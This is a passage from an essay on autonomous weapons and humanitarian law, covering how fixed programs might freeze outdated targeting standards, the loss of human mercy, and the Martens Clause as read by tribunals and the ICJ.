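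Good commanders sometimes change their minds about what is acceptable, and over a longer period this revision of standards may be lost. In 1944 many respected air commanders approved of bombing whole districts of cities. Additional Protocol I later prohibited attacks that treat separate military objectives in a town as a single target. A program that copied the most respected commanders of 1944 would have kept approving such raids until someone changed it. The machine could cause this loss if people trusted it enough to stop arguing about its decisions. They could avoid this by continuing to review those decisions and revise the program.

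The argument about mercy in *Programmed to Obey* concerns another gap, between judging that an attack is lawful and deciding to carry it out. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers, though he admitted that he was also a poor shot. The soldier was a lawful target, so a program that matched a good commander's legal verdict would have allowed the shot. The article raises the concern that autonomous weapons would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized". Engineers could program some leniency, but the article's argument rests on a person's freedom to refrain for reasons that nobody foresaw.

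Heller replies that sparing lawful targets may have unintended consequences that make war less humane overall. Even if he is wrong, the rules on attacks do not require mercy, so using a machine that lacks it would not change what they require.

### The Martens Clause

One provision refers directly to values that the rules on attacks leave unstated. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, when states could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Under its modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases that treaties do not cover.

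Some lawyers read the Martens Clause narrowly, as confirming only that custom still applies where a treaty has a gap. Others read it broadly, so that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience can prohibit a weapon by themselves. The Yugoslavia tribunal took a middle position in its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, holding that these principles are not independent sources of law but that judges must refer to them when a rule is not precise or rigorous enough.

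That intermediate reading could help preserve the meaning of "excessive", a very imprecise legal term. A court could use it to reject a fixed casualty number that ignores the military advantage. However, the proportionality rule already requires comparing casualties with that advantage, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target already prohibits thoughtless approval. The clause would make the most difference to the program that matches good commanders, since that program might break no other rule.

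Schmitt has argued against using the clause in this way, because its role is to fill gaps and treaties already regulate attacks in detail. Others can reply that those treaties leave a gap, since they do not specify whether software may make the required assessments. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* describes a wider division between people who would reinterpret legal principles to keep up with military technology and people who think those principles derive from fundamental moral ones and cannot be reinterpreted. Even a judge who held the second view would still have to decide what humanity requires if the machine would kill fewer people.

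Public conscience is no easier to establish. Opinion polls are an obvious source, but people may answer differently if told that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But in the same opinion, the court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

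Human rights law may offer firmer support for a requirement of human control. *Programmed to Obey* finds more support in a UN Human Rights Committee comment on the right to life than in the general principles of IHL. The comment, which the article quotes, warned that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, though raising such questions does not amount to a ban.

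The Martens Clause keeps humanity and conscience within the law, where states and courts can appeal to them. This matters more now that, according to Human Rights Watch, the Geneva text no longer refers to ethical considerations. But the clause has an effect only if people are willing to invoke it. If an army's officers, lawyers and judges have all stopped asking what a rule is for, the clause cannot restore the rule's content.
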